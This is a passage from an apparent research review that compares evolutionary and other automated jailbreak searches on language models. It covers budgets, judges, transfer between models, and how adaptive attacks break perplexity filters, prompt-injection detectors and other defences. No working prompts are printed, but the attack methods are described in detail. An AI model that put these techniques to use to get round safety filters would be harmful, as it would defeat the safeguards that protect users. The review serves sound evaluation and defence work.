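| Niches | Queries for each | Chance of success in each | Weaknesses found on average |
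|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Almost 100% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 97% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 56% | 5.6 |
| 20 | 50 | 10% | 2.1 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.3% | 0.1 |

Spreading the search over ten niches finds more than five times as many weaknesses as concentrating on one, but spreading it over 50 usually finds none. The best number depends on how hard each weakness is to reach, which the tester doesn't know in advance. The slow improvement of ToxSearch-S fits this pattern. Its runs typically ended with about 19 species, so 1,000 prompts would allow only about 50 for each.

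Niches in real searches are less isolated than those in the table. In MAP-Elites, a mutation that changes a prompt's strategy puts the child in a different cell, where it can still benefit from its parent's other features. EvoFlint also has a language model write one to three lessons about the target after each generation, and it uses the lessons that seem helpful to create strategies in every category. Each extra niche takes less search effort when more of this knowledge carries over.

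### Who decides what counts as different

Mitra's grid can show only combinations of the strategies and encodings that its designer listed. A weakness outside the list has no cell of its own, and the same trick could fill six cells if it appeared at six different lengths. Having a person choose and name every category also makes the grid easy for a safety team to read.

Shelar and Desell argue that speciation avoids this limit because the groups emerge during the search. But someone still has to choose how to measure distance and where to draw the line. They grouped the same 100 starting prompts using different weights for the prompts' meaning and the replies' scores, and kept the threshold at 0.25:

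| Weight on the prompt's meaning | Weight on the reply's scores | Species | Prompts left in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 90 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7 | 56 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 7 |

The number of species ranged from none to ten, even though the prompts were identical each time. The way the program runs can also change the count. When Shelar and Desell divided the work among four parallel processes with the same settings and budget, the median number of species at the end rose from 19 to 40, with no reliable increase in peak toxicity. The number of weaknesses found may not rise in proportion to the number of species.

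## Does evolution find jailbreaks better than other kinds of search?

There is little evidence that evolution finds jailbreaks better than other kinds of search. In a small test with equal budgets, a genetic algorithm beat a simpler random search. In a larger comparison of 13 attacks, the one most like an evolutionary search came fifth. Many comparisons give the methods different budgets, starting prompts or stopping rules, any of which could explain the result.

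### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test changes only the search method and keeps everything else the same.

| Keep the same | What could otherwise explain a win |
|---|---|
| Requests | One method faced easier requests |
| Query budget | One method had more tries |
| Starting prompts | One method began with prompts that already worked |
| Final judge, with no role in the search | One method exploited the errors of the judge that guided it |
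| Number of runs, each with its own random seed | One method had a lucky run |

The test also needs a control without selection, which applies the same mutation operator to the starting prompts and uses the same number of queries, but never mutates the variants that score well. If 2% of the control's variants work, a sample of 100 will contain at least one success 87% of the time. An evolutionary search that also succeeds on 87% of requests with 100 queries would have gained nothing from selection.

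Hill climbing, which some jailbreak papers call random search, is another useful control. It keeps one candidate, changes it at random, and accepts the change only if the score improves. If hill climbing beats unselected sampling, selection helps. If a genetic algorithm beats hill climbing, keeping a population and recombining its members probably helps too.

Repeated runs matter because results vary a lot by chance. *SoK* tests the stability of GPTFuzzer, an attack that mutates human-written jailbreak templates and uses the most promising ones as the next parents. GPTFuzzer produced ten prompts for each of 12 questions. Judging by the reported spreads, some of the ten prompts worked and others failed on seven of the questions, so a single try could have given either result.

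### What a search costs

Query counts alone are a poor measure of how long a search takes. When Liu and colleagues compared AutoDAN with GCG, they allowed GCG 1,000 steps per request instead of its standard 500. If they kept the usual 512 suffixes per step, GCG could score 512,000 suffixes per request. AutoDAN with a population of 16 would score at most 1,600 prompts in 100 rounds. GCG could make 320 times as many evaluations, yet it took only 29% longer on the same graphics processor (922 seconds per request, against 715).

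The likely reason is that GCG's inputs are short and the processor can score many of them at once. AutoDAN's prompts are hundreds of words long, and the target model also has to write replies, which the program checks for refusals.

Tokens are a better common unit. *SoK* measures cost as

cost = Σ (prompt tokens + output tokens)

where the sum covers calls to the target and to any helper models. A 600-token prompt with a 300-token reply costs 900 tokens. Scoring a 15-token opening after a 40-token request and suffix costs 55, so one query of the longer kind costs as much as 16 of the shorter.

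Counting only queries to the target can leave out much of the computation a search uses. Sun and Karafili limit the number of target queries in their evolutionary search, but they don't count the call to Llama Guard 3 that each evaluation also makes. This 8-billion-parameter classifier is larger than any of the three models under attack.

### A genetic algorithm against random search

In *A Genetic Algorithm Framework for Jailbreaking Large Language Models*, Bonin, Cusin and colleagues (2025) compared a genetic algorithm with a form of hill climbing. Both searched for a 25-token suffix against Llama 3 8B Instruct, used the same prompt template, and scored 50,000 suffixes per run. They ran each method 30 times in each of five settings.

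Fitness was the probability that the reply would begin with one chosen compliant word, summed over one to five training requests. A run with five requests needed 250,000 passes through the model.

The genetic algorithm ran for 1,000 generations with a population of 50 suffixes. It used tournament selection with groups of five and one-point crossover, and replaced each token with 8% probability. The random search kept one suffix and tried changing four of its tokens at a time.

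The genetic algorithm reached a higher fitness than the random search in every setting, with a median probability of about 75% for the chosen word. In a test on 50 new requests, a reply succeeded if it began with the chosen word and was at least three times as long as the target opening. The genetic algorithm's median success rate was between 80% and 90% when it had trained on at least two requests, while the random search's median exceeded 50% in only one of the five settings.

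The gap shrank when Bonin and colleagues also accepted two other compliant openings. Both methods then had medians above 80%. The genetic algorithm's were still higher, but the results overlapped considerably in two settings. Much of its original lead therefore came from producing the exact word that the fitness score rewarded. Neither version of the test checked whether the replies were harmful.

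Smaller changes may explain part of the evolutionary search's remaining lead. It gave each of the 25 tokens an 8% chance of changing, so it changed two on average, while the random search always changed four. Once a suffix works fairly well, changing four tokens at once is more likely to spoil it. The random search might have done better with smaller changes.

When each request gets its own suffix, a better search also has little room to raise the success rate on Llama 3 8B. *SoK* tests the original version of this random search, under the name LLM-Adaptive, and reports a 97% success rate on the same model. A genetic algorithm could still use fewer queries or find suffixes that each work on more requests.

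### The Southampton comparison with AutoDAN

Sun and Karafili, at the University of Southampton, tested a genetic algorithm and an evolution strategy, limited to eight generations. Their genetic algorithm keeps ten prompts, swaps whole blocks of text between parents, and then replaces or deletes words at random. The evolution strategy has no crossover and instead keeps the two fittest prompts and makes 14 mutated copies of them in each generation. Both methods also add some new prompts during the search.

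Most of the fitness score comes from Llama Guard's rating of how harmful the conversation is. A smaller part measures how closely the prompt resembles the test item, to keep the prompt on topic. A search ends and counts as a success when a reply contains no refusal phrase.

| Target | System prompt | No attack | Genetic algorithm | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | No | 65.3% | 82.1% | 91.3% |
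| Llama 2 7B | Yes | 0.9% | 23.5% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | No | 72.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | 13.2% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | Yes | 19.9% | 100% | 100% |

This measure of success can mean little. In the "no attack" column, Llama 2 without a system prompt gave none of the listed refusals for 65.3% of the test items. The items came from AdvBench's file of 574 harmful strings, not its more widely used list of requests.

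The evolution strategy did better on Llama 2, but it may have had more queries. Sun and Karafili describe the query limit as proportional to the population size and number of generations, which gives 80 queries per item for the genetic algorithm and 112 for the evolution strategy. If every query had the same independent chance of success, 40% more queries would raise the genetic algorithm's success rates from 82.1% to 91.0% and from 23.5% to 31.3%, almost the same as the evolution strategy's. However, the evolution strategy took only 9% longer on Llama 2 with the system prompt, so the real difference in queries may have been smaller.

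The comparison with AutoDAN left out its GPT-based mutation. On Vicuna, all four methods succeeded on at least 98.7% of items. On Llama 2, the success rates were 23.5% for the genetic algorithm, 30.3% for the evolution strategy, 37.9% for AutoDAN-GA and 61.3% for AutoDAN-HGA. AutoDAN has access to the target's token probabilities, which may explain its lead on Llama 2, the harder model.

But the comparison may not have tested all the methods on the same data. The paper says it used AdvBench's list of requests, yet the success rates and run times for the two Southampton methods are identical to those for the 574 strings.

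The methods may also have been tested with different system prompts. The Southampton figures of 23.5% and 30.3% match the results on Llama 2 with its system prompt, while AutoDAN-HGA's 61.3% is very close to the 60.8% that Liu and colleagues reported without a system prompt. If AutoDAN also ran without one here, the comparable Southampton results are 82.1% and 91.3%, which would put the black-box methods ahead.

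Sun and Karafili justify the eight-generation limit with two fitness curves from a 64-generation search on one difficult item. Both curves rise early and then stay level for long stretches. But the plotted scores lie between about 0.1 and 0.24, and a prompt's similarity to the test item alone can contribute up to 0.2. The early rise could therefore mean that the prompts grew more similar to the item while the replies stayed harmless. A single item is also weak evidence for a limit that applies to every search.

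### Does random mutation waste queries?

Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *When LLM Meets DRL*, argue that genetic algorithms are inefficient because they choose mutations at random. Their attack, RLbreaker, trains a small neural network to choose them. The network receives an embedding of the current prompt and picks one of five operations, such as shortening the prompt or crossing it with another. GPT-3.5 then carries out the operation. During training, the reward is higher when the target model's reply is closer in meaning to a reference answer.

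To show the cost of randomness, they consider a search for one marked cell in an n × n grid. Visiting the cells in order takes at most n² visits. If a program guesses at random, the number of guesses m that gives a 95% chance of success satisfies

1 − (1 − 1/n²)^m = 0.95, so m ≈ 3n²

They conclude that random search needs three times as many visits, but this gap arises because the program can guess the same cell more than once. If the marked cell is equally likely to be anywhere on a 10 × 10 grid, random guessing takes 100 tries on average with repeats and 50.5 without them, the same as visiting the cells in order.

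Neither method in the example resembles a genetic algorithm, because the program gets no useful score until it finds the cell. Suppose instead that each cell shows its distance from the marked one. A program starts in the corner opposite the marked cell and repeatedly tries one of the four directions at random, moving only if the distance falls. It would need about 43 tries on average on a 10 × 10 grid and about 420 on a 100 × 100 grid. Visiting the cells row by row from the same corner would take 100 and 10,000 tries. The program picks directions at random, but selection guides it to the cell by keeping only the moves that bring it closer.

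A jailbreak score is less dependable than a distance on a grid, so choosing better mutations could still save queries. In ToxSearch, the best operator produced elite prompts 8.3% of the time, compared with an average of 4.3% across all 12 operators. Always using the best one would have roughly doubled the number of elite prompts, if its success rate had held up. A network that chooses the operator to suit each prompt might gain more.

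Evolutionary searches can use feedback in this way too. NAAMSE uses the latest score to choose between exploring and mutating, and RedDarwin's coding agent reads transcripts of failed attempts before it edits a program. The criticism therefore applies to random operator choice, as in GPTFuzzer, but not to evolutionary search in general.

### How RLbreaker compared with evolutionary attacks

Chen and colleagues trained RLbreaker on 40% of AdvBench and tested it on the rest. These are the success rates according to a GPT-4 judge:

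| Target | RLbreaker | AutoDAN-GA | GPTFuzzer | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 100% | 73.4% | 71.6% | 85.9% |
| Vicuna-13b | 91.3% | 80.3% | 80.9% | 69.4% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 74.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% | 50.3% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 52.5% | 14.7% | 15.0% | 6.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 100% | 67.5% | 56.9% | 11.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.9% | Not tested | 10.3% | Not tested |

RLbreaker used the same GPT-4 judge to stop its search and to measure its success, so any reply the judge wrongly accepted counted as a success. With this stopping rule, success rates on Llama-2-7b-chat rose to 48.4% for AutoDAN, 46.9% for GPTFuzzer and 57.8% for GCG, still well below RLbreaker's 74.1%.

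GPTFuzzer and RLbreaker score much closer together on GPTFuzzer's own harmful-content classifier, which GPTFuzzer uses to decide when to stop. By that measure, GPTFuzzer equalled RLbreaker on both Vicuna models, beat it on Mixtral, and was within about five points on Llama-2-70b-chat and GPT-3.5. Chen and colleagues trust the GPT-4 judge more because the classifier can accept harmful-sounding replies that don't answer the request. Even so, each attack looks better on the measure it uses for stopping.

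The budgets are also unclear. The paper limits each method to 10,000 target queries, including training for RLbreaker and GPTFuzzer. But on the smaller models it also allows GCG up to 1,000 steps for each of roughly 300 requests, which would far exceed that limit.

To test the network's contribution, Chen and colleagues replaced it with random choices among the same operations, and the success rate fell noticeably. But RLbreaker starts its tests with prompt structures it created during training, while the random version had no training. Some of the drop may come from worse starting prompts, unless both versions started with the same structures. The random version also didn't select among competing candidates, so the experiment doesn't compare RLbreaker with a genetic algorithm that uses the same operations.

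### Thirteen attacks on the same requests

*HarmBench*, an early broad comparison from 2024, found that GCG did about as well as AutoDAN on Vicuna-7b and far better on Llama-2-7b-chat. The comparison wasn't fully independent, because Andy Zou helped develop both GCG and *HarmBench*.

*SoK*, from May 2026, compares 13 attacks on ten models, using 200 requests from *HarmBench*. It doesn't test AutoDAN or GCG, so GPTFuzzer is the closest of the 13 to an evolutionary search. Each attack ran with the settings from its original paper, so the budgets weren't equal. The table shows eight of the attacks, with token usage measured on Llama 3 8B.

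| Attack | Approach | Success, ten models | Success, Llama 3 8B | Tokens per request | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Human-designed strategy | 66.6% | 66.0% | 5,682 | 8,600 |
| ActorBreaker | Conversation over several turns | 61.4% | 68.0% | 81,789 | 120,000 |
| LLM-Adaptive | Random search for a suffix | 57.7% | 97.0% | 444,005 | 458,000 |
| CodeAttacker | Human-designed strategy | 54.6% | 57.5% | 889 | 1,500 |
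| GPTFuzzer | Mutated templates | 52.2% | 23.0% | 15,959 | 69,000 |
| PAIR | Rewriting by a language model | 50.2% | 37.0% | 74,162 | 200,000 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Library of learned strategies | 40.2% | 40.0% | 57,205 | 143,000 |
| Best-of-N | Random variations | 18.1% | 11.0% | 28,781 | 262,000 |

The final column is the number of tokens per request divided by the success rate on Llama 3 8B, assuming that the average token count includes failed requests. By this estimate, GPTFuzzer used fewer tokens per success than the other automated searches in the table, but the two human-designed strategies used far fewer and succeeded more often. GPTFuzzer averaged 121 seconds per request, close to PAIR's 112 and well below LLM-Adaptive's 668.

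GPTFuzzer's success rate varied widely between models, which its average doesn't show. It succeeded on at least 85% of requests to four models, but on 9% of requests to o1-mini and 1% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced both.

The ranking also changes with the requests. *SoK* includes a second test on nine of the models, with new requests chosen to have little overlap with *HarmBench*. Averaged over those nine, GPTFuzzer's success rate fell from 50.9% to 29.0%, while AutoDAN-Turbo's rose from 43.4% to 68.7%. The individual figures aren't entirely reliable, because two tables in the paper list different success rates for GPTFuzzer, 30% and 78%, on what appears to be the same model and requests. Using the higher figure would raise GPTFuzzer's average only to about 34%, still well below AutoDAN-Turbo's.

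### Sampling without selection

Best-of-N is the closest of these attacks to a control without selection, because it tries random variations of a prompt and doesn't build new prompts from the better ones. GPTFuzzer beat it on eight of the ten models in *SoK*. But GPTFuzzer begins with human-written jailbreak templates and has a language model rewrite them, whereas Best-of-N makes only superficial changes to the text. The better starting prompts and mutations could explain GPTFuzzer's lead even if selection didn't help.

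Best-of-N also seems to have had a small budget. It failed on 89% of the requests to Llama 3 8B, and each failure should have used every available try, yet it averaged only 28,781 tokens per request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes a version that allows up to 10,000 tries, which would leave fewer than three tokens per try.

None of these studies compares an evolutionary search with sampling that uses the same starting prompts, mutations and query budget but without selection. The random search that Bonin and colleagues used doesn't provide this comparison, because it also selects, keeping the best suffix so far and trying to improve it.

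The initial population of an evolutionary run is a small sample of prompts produced before any selection. In the Southampton experiments, searches on the weaker models often ended within a few generations, so selection had little time to contribute. Sun and Karafili take these early endings as a sign that the initial prompts were already strong.

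## Do evolved prompts work on other models and against defences?

Evolved prompts often work on requests they weren't made for, and on other models that are no harder to jailbreak than the one they were evolved on. They transfer poorly to models with much stronger safeguards. Readable prompts get past a filter that stops gibberish, and a search that adapts to a defence usually beats it if allowed enough attempts. Defenders can reuse evolved prompts for testing and training. A long search also produces traffic that a provider may be able to detect.

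### Transfer to new requests

Transfer between requests and transfer between models need separate tests, because a prompt could work on every request to one model and fail on all other models. To measure transfer between requests, Liu and colleagues took the prompt that AutoDAN had made for one AdvBench request and tried it on the next 20 requests. The table gives success rates as measured by the phrase list.

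| Prompt or attack | Vicuna-7b, own request | Vicuna-7b, next 20 | Llama-2-7b-chat, own request | Llama-2-7b-chat, next 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written DAN prompt | 34.2% | 34.2% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GCG | 97.1% | 30.6% | 45.4% | 12.9% |
| AutoDAN-GA | 97.3% | 78.9% | 56.2% | 25.8% |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 97.7% | 81.0% | 60.8% | 28.1% |

When its prompts were reused on new requests, AutoDAN-HGA kept 83% of its success rate on Vicuna and 46% on Llama 2, while GCG kept about 30% on each. AutoDAN scores each prompt on only one request, so the search doesn't reward prompts for working on others. The evolved prompts still did far better on new requests than the DAN prompt they came from, which means that much of the improvement wasn't specific to one request.

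The comparison with GCG is less informative because GCG optimised each suffix for a single request in this test. It can also optimise one suffix for many requests at once, and that version would be the natural baseline.

### Transfer to new models

Liu and colleagues also tried each prompt, with its original request, on the other two models. Each cell gives AutoDAN-HGA's success rate and then GCG's, again measured by the phrase list.

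| Made for | Tried on Vicuna-7b | Tried on Guanaco-7b | Tried on Llama-2-7b-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | – | 70.6% / 11.9% | 6.4% / 2.7% |
| Guanaco-7b | 73.7% / 14.0% | – | 6.4% / 2.3% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 72.9% / 13.7% | 73.1% / 11.5% | – |

The prompts AutoDAN evolved on Llama 2 worked on Vicuna 72.9% of the time, more often than on Llama 2 itself (60.8%). Those it evolved on Vicuna worked on Llama 2 only 6.4% of the time. Prompts from Guanaco worked on Vicuna about as often as those from Llama 2, and on Llama 2 about as rarely as those from Vicuna. The asymmetry therefore seems to come mainly from how hard each model is to jailbreak.

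OpenAI's models showed the same contrast. On a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, AutoDAN-HGA's prompts evolved on Llama 2 succeeded 65.8% of the time, and those evolved on Vicuna succeeded 70.8% of the time. The original DAN prompt worked on only 2 of the 520 requests. OpenAI may have acted against that widely shared prompt without stopping reworded versions of it.

On GPT-4-0613, AutoDAN-GA succeeded on 5 requests (0.96%) and AutoDAN-HGA on 4 (0.77%). AutoDAN's table lists GCG at 0.04%, which would be a fifth of one request and is probably a misprint. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, list AutoDAN at 26.4% on GPT-4 and say they took such figures from the original papers. That figure conflicts with AutoDAN's table, and its origin is unclear.

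All these models are obsolete, and evolved attacks have changed too. RedDarwin evolves programs that can adapt to each model's replies. These programs averaged 64.6% on three newer models that the search hadn't used.

### Do readable prompts overfit less?

A prompt overfits when it depends on quirks of the model that the search used. Liu and colleagues suggest that GCG's suffixes overfit because GCG follows one model's gradients token by token, and that AutoDAN's readable prompts instead exploit weaknesses that many models share.

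The transfer table fits this explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of readability, because AutoDAN's prompts are also much longer and begin from a human-written jailbreak. Before any search, that jailbreak worked on 34.2% of requests to Vicuna, more than twice the rate of the GCG suffixes transferred from other models.

*SoK* tests transfer more widely, though it leaves out GCG and the original AutoDAN. It generated prompts on four models and tried them on three others. The transfer ratio is the success rate on the new model divided by the rate on the original one.

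| Attack | Success on new models | Average transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 43.4% | 0.46 |
| PAP | 35.8% | 0.90 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.0% | 0.65 |
| PAIR | 28.4% | 1.34 |
| GPTFuzzer | 7.8% | 0.31 |
| Best-of-N | 4.1% | 0.42 |

GPTFuzzer's mutated templates are readable but ranked near the bottom for transfer, so readability alone is not enough. The best attack, LLM-Adaptive, combines its token suffix with a readable template, so the template may account for some of its transfer.

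A low success rate on the original model inflates these ratios. An attack that succeeds on 2.5% of requests to the original model and 10% to another has a ratio of 4, though it rarely works on either. *SoK* suggests that ratios above 1 occur because prompts made against a well-protected model can easily overcome a weaker one, as happened with AutoDAN's prompts from Llama 2.

Lin and colleagues used Llama-2-7b-chat to generate prompts with GCG and with PAIR, whose prompts are readable, and compared their success rates on six models. GCG's ranged from 1.4% on Llama-2-13b-chat to 96.1% on a Mistral model. PAIR's prompts transferred more evenly, with rates between 56.2% and 85.6%. However, a reply counted as a success if it contained none of the phrases on a list of refusals. PAIR succeeded on 85.6% of requests to GPT-4 by this measure, but the replies averaged only 2.16 on a harmfulness scale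 from 1 to 5, so many were probably not very harmful.

GCG succeeded 92.3% of the time on Vicuna-13b in this study and 13.7% of the time on Vicuna-7b in AutoDAN's. The model sizes and GCG settings differ, but the gap is too large for either paper to establish how well GCG transfers in general.

Lin and colleagues argue that readable prompts also overfit. When they swapped two parts of the added text in one example of each attack, the text drew less of the model's focus away from the harmful words. This is weak evidence of overfitting, because swapping parts of an ordinary paragraph can also spoil it.

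Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on readability. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten replies to each from 20 open models. A prompt's strength is its average judge score over the ten replies. To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 others that each model represents most similarly. The models' similarity is

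shared neighbour links / all neighbour links in either model

If 50 of the 100 neighbours matched for every prompt, the similarity would be 50/150, or 0.33.

When two models were very similar, a prompt's strength on one always predicted well whether it would succeed on the other. Prompts also transferred well between some dissimilar models. Angell and colleagues then trained models to imitate others, using only harmless replies from the models being imitated. This increased similarity and made jailbreaks transfer better. It is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experiment changed similarity directly.

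Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't explain AutoDAN's asymmetry. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions of each pair, so their results don't address the asymmetry. How well the new model resists jailbreaks explains it more simply. Prompt strength may still matter within a pair of models, and AutoDAN doesn't select for prompts that work repeatedly because it stops at its first apparent success.

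### Why perplexity filters miss readable prompts

Liu and colleagues tested a filter that rejects prompts with high perplexity, and set its limit using the perplexity of AdvBench's requests. The filter cut GCG's success rate from 97.1% to 39.2% on Vicuna, from 98.1% to 40.6% on Guanaco and from 45.4% to zero on Llama 2. AutoDAN-HGA's success rates didn't change on any of the three models, whether measured by the phrase list or by the judge.

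GCG's prompts had a higher average perplexity on Vicuna (1,532) than on Llama 2 (1,028), yet more of the Vicuna prompts passed the perplexity filter. A few extreme values can raise an average, and the filter checks each prompt separately, so many of the Vicuna prompts must have been below the limit.

Adding ordinary text to a prompt that contains gibberish also lowers its perplexity, because perplexity averages over every token. Suppose a prompt has 20 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 20, and 20 gibberish tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Its perplexity is about 447. With 380 ordinary tokens and the same 20 gibberish ones, it falls to about 27. A filter can avoid this problem by scoring short stretches separately, since the gibberish alone has a perplexity of 10,000. This doesn't help against AutoDAN, whose text is ordinary prose throughout.

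A lower limit would catch some readable jailbreaks but would also block harmless messages. A small model trained mainly on English prose can assign low probability to computer code, lists of names and text that mixes languages. Liu and colleagues don't report how many harmless messages their filter would reject.

### Paraphrasing and adversarial training

Liu and colleagues tested two more defences on 100 requests to Vicuna. They used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase every prompt before passing it to Vicuna and, separately, fine-tuned Vicuna on data that included attack examples (adversarial training).

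| Attack | No defence | Paraphrasing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 97% | 6% | 94% |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 97% | 68% | 93% |

The paraphraser usually dropped GCG's suffixes, because they had no meaning to preserve. It kept the meaning of AutoDAN's prompts, and most of them still worked. Adversarial training had little effect on either attack. With only 100 requests, a fall of four points could be chance.

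Paraphrasing adds a model call to every message and can change the meaning of harmless ones. Liu and colleagues measured neither effect. They also tested the paraphraser on finished prompts, but an attacker who knew about it could include it in the search.

Optimising an attack against a defence can greatly increase its success rate. Lin and colleagues' attack succeeded on every request to Llama-2-13b-chat without a defence. Its success rate fell to 11.2% when they added Llama Guard 3 as a filter, then rose to 60.7% when they included the filter in the attack's optimisation.

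### Retesting defences with attacks fitted to each

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should always test defences with adaptive attacks. They retested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in the original papers. They used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm with mutations suggested by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

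Some of the defences address jailbreaks and the rest address prompt injection, in which text in a document or web page makes a model act against its user's wishes. The table shows some of the results.

| Type of defence | Defence | Threat | Automated attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | Genetic algorithm | Above 95% |
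| Instructions in the prompt | RPO | Jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | Genetic algorithm | 96% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Prompt injection | Genetic algorithm | Above 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | Prompt injection | Genetic algorithm | 71% |
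| Hidden check | MELON | Prompt injection | Genetic algorithm | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

A fixed set of older attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Those results therefore showed almost nothing about how the defences would cope with a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand, so the high rates don't come from an automated judge's mistakes.

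The genetic algorithm's results all concern prompt injection. Other methods broke both jailbreak defences in the table, so the main results don't show how well the genetic algorithm would work against a jailbreak defence. When attacking the detectors, it also received their confidence scores, which a real service could withhold.

Human testers succeeded in every scenario. On a selected subset, they succeeded in all cases and the genetic algorithm in 69%. But the human figure counts a success by any participant. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of beating a defence, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%.

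### What happens with a smaller budget

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much the attack costs. That is a sensible standard for a claim of security, but it doesn't show how often someone with a few hours and a small budget would succeed. A defence that fails their test may still stop many casual attempts, as they point out about detectors.

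*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how success grows with the number of attempts. An evolving attacker tried to extract three secrets from a model's system prompt, making ten attempts per round and keeping the best five as parents. After 25 rounds, or 250 attempts, it had fully compromised only the undefended model, although the defences that relied on the model had begun to leak. When five of these defences were tested individually, the attacker extracted all three secrets from each after 39 to 277 rounds, or about 390 to 2,770 attempts. Stopping at 250 attempts would have made them look much safer than they were.

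One defence, which used ordinary code to block any reply containing text from the system prompt, had no recorded leaks. But the scoring also looked for exact copies of that text, so a secret in an altered form would have passed the filter without counting as a leak. The test therefore partly guaranteed the perfect result. The paper also gives the total for six runs of 5,000 attempts each as 15,000, but the correct total is 30,000.

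Defences that fail separately may still work well together. Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but when they combined all the defences except the output filter, 5,000 attempts produced 23 minor leaks and extracted no secrets. The worst leak scored 0.10, while a single secret would have scored 0.30.

Some of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences. The experiment also concerns known secrets. An exact-match filter can't detect a harmful answer that nobody has written down in advance, so stopping jailbreaks requires a classifier, which can make mistakes.

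### Layers of classifiers and their false alarms

*SoK* tested five defences on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. It measures the effect of a defence as the relative fall in an attack's success rate:

(rate without defence − rate with defence) / rate without defence

The table gives this reduction for GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN-Turbo, first on Mistral and then on Llama.

| Defence | How it works | GPTFuzzer | AutoDAN-Turbo | Added time |
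|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfReminder | Adds safety instructions | 70.3% / 93.5% | 53.0% / 98.8% | 1.4 s |
| Llama Guard | Classifies the prompt | 98.3% / 95.7% | 31.5% / 0% | 0.8 s |
| Hidden State Guard | Reads the model's internal state | 98.8% / 100% | 99.4% / 100% | 3.2 s |
| Aligner | Rewrites the reply | 84.7% / 71.7% | 24.5% / 61.3% | 29.7 s |
| CircuitBreaker | Fine-tunes the model | 97.0% / 87.0% | 82.9% / 90.0% | 0.2 s |

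Llama Guard stopped nearly all of GPTFuzzer's mutated templates but had no effect on AutoDAN-Turbo's prompts to Llama. A developer who tested Llama Guard on only one of these attacks would misjudge how well it works.

Hidden State Guard did best in these tests. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) also finds signals that reveal jailbreak prompts in the internal states of several families of models. But in *SoK*'s tests, Hidden State Guard reduced one multi-turn attack by only 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama. None of these attacks was designed for a particular defence. CircuitBreaker also did well here, but Nasr and colleagues beat it every time.

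*SoK* uses maths and logic problems to measure how defences affect ordinary users, and most of the defences caused little or no loss of accuracy. These problems look nothing like jailbreaks, so they would reveal few false alarms. Questions about medicine or computer security would be a harder test.

False alarms matter because attacks are rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is a jailbreak attempt, and a classifier catches 95% of attempts while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless requests. In a million requests, it catches 95 attacks and flags about 10,000 harmless requests. If a second classifier with the same error rates checks only the flagged requests, and its errors are independent of the first's, about 90 attacks and 100 harmless requests remain flagged.

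Layering can therefore remove most false alarms while missing only slightly more attacks. But independence is a strong assumption, and an attacker can search for prompts that fool both classifiers. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked when they combined several guardrails, and that the detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

Transfer between models could provide another layer of defence. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes an AutoDAN prompt made for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that also drew an unsafe reply from a model about 560 times smaller. The paper examines whether defenders could use this transfer to screen prompts with a small model. Such a model takes little compute to run, but it could also reply unsafely to a harmless question, causing a false alarm.

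### Evolved prompts as training data and tests

Developers can train a model to refuse evolved prompts, but this may not protect it against new attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that defences trained on existing attacks failed against adaptive ones. They point to earlier work on image classifiers, where training helped when developers generated new attacks against the current model throughout training. For an evolutionary search, this would mean repeating the search as the model changes, instead of training once on a stored set of prompts.

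Stored prompts are still useful for regression testing, in which a developer reruns old tests on each new version. This shows whether an update has made a previously blocked prompt work again. Each attempt takes one reply, so trying 500 prompts ten times each would take 5,000 replies. Passing such a test only shows that old weaknesses haven't returned. GPT-3.5, for example, resisted the original DAN prompt, but reworded versions succeeded.

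*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) combines regular retraining of a detector with a monitor that looks for reusable jailbreaks. When a model gives a harmful reply, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak text from the request it accompanied. It then tries that text with other requests and counts the kinds of harm in the replies. Text that produces many kinds of harm is probably a general jailbreak.

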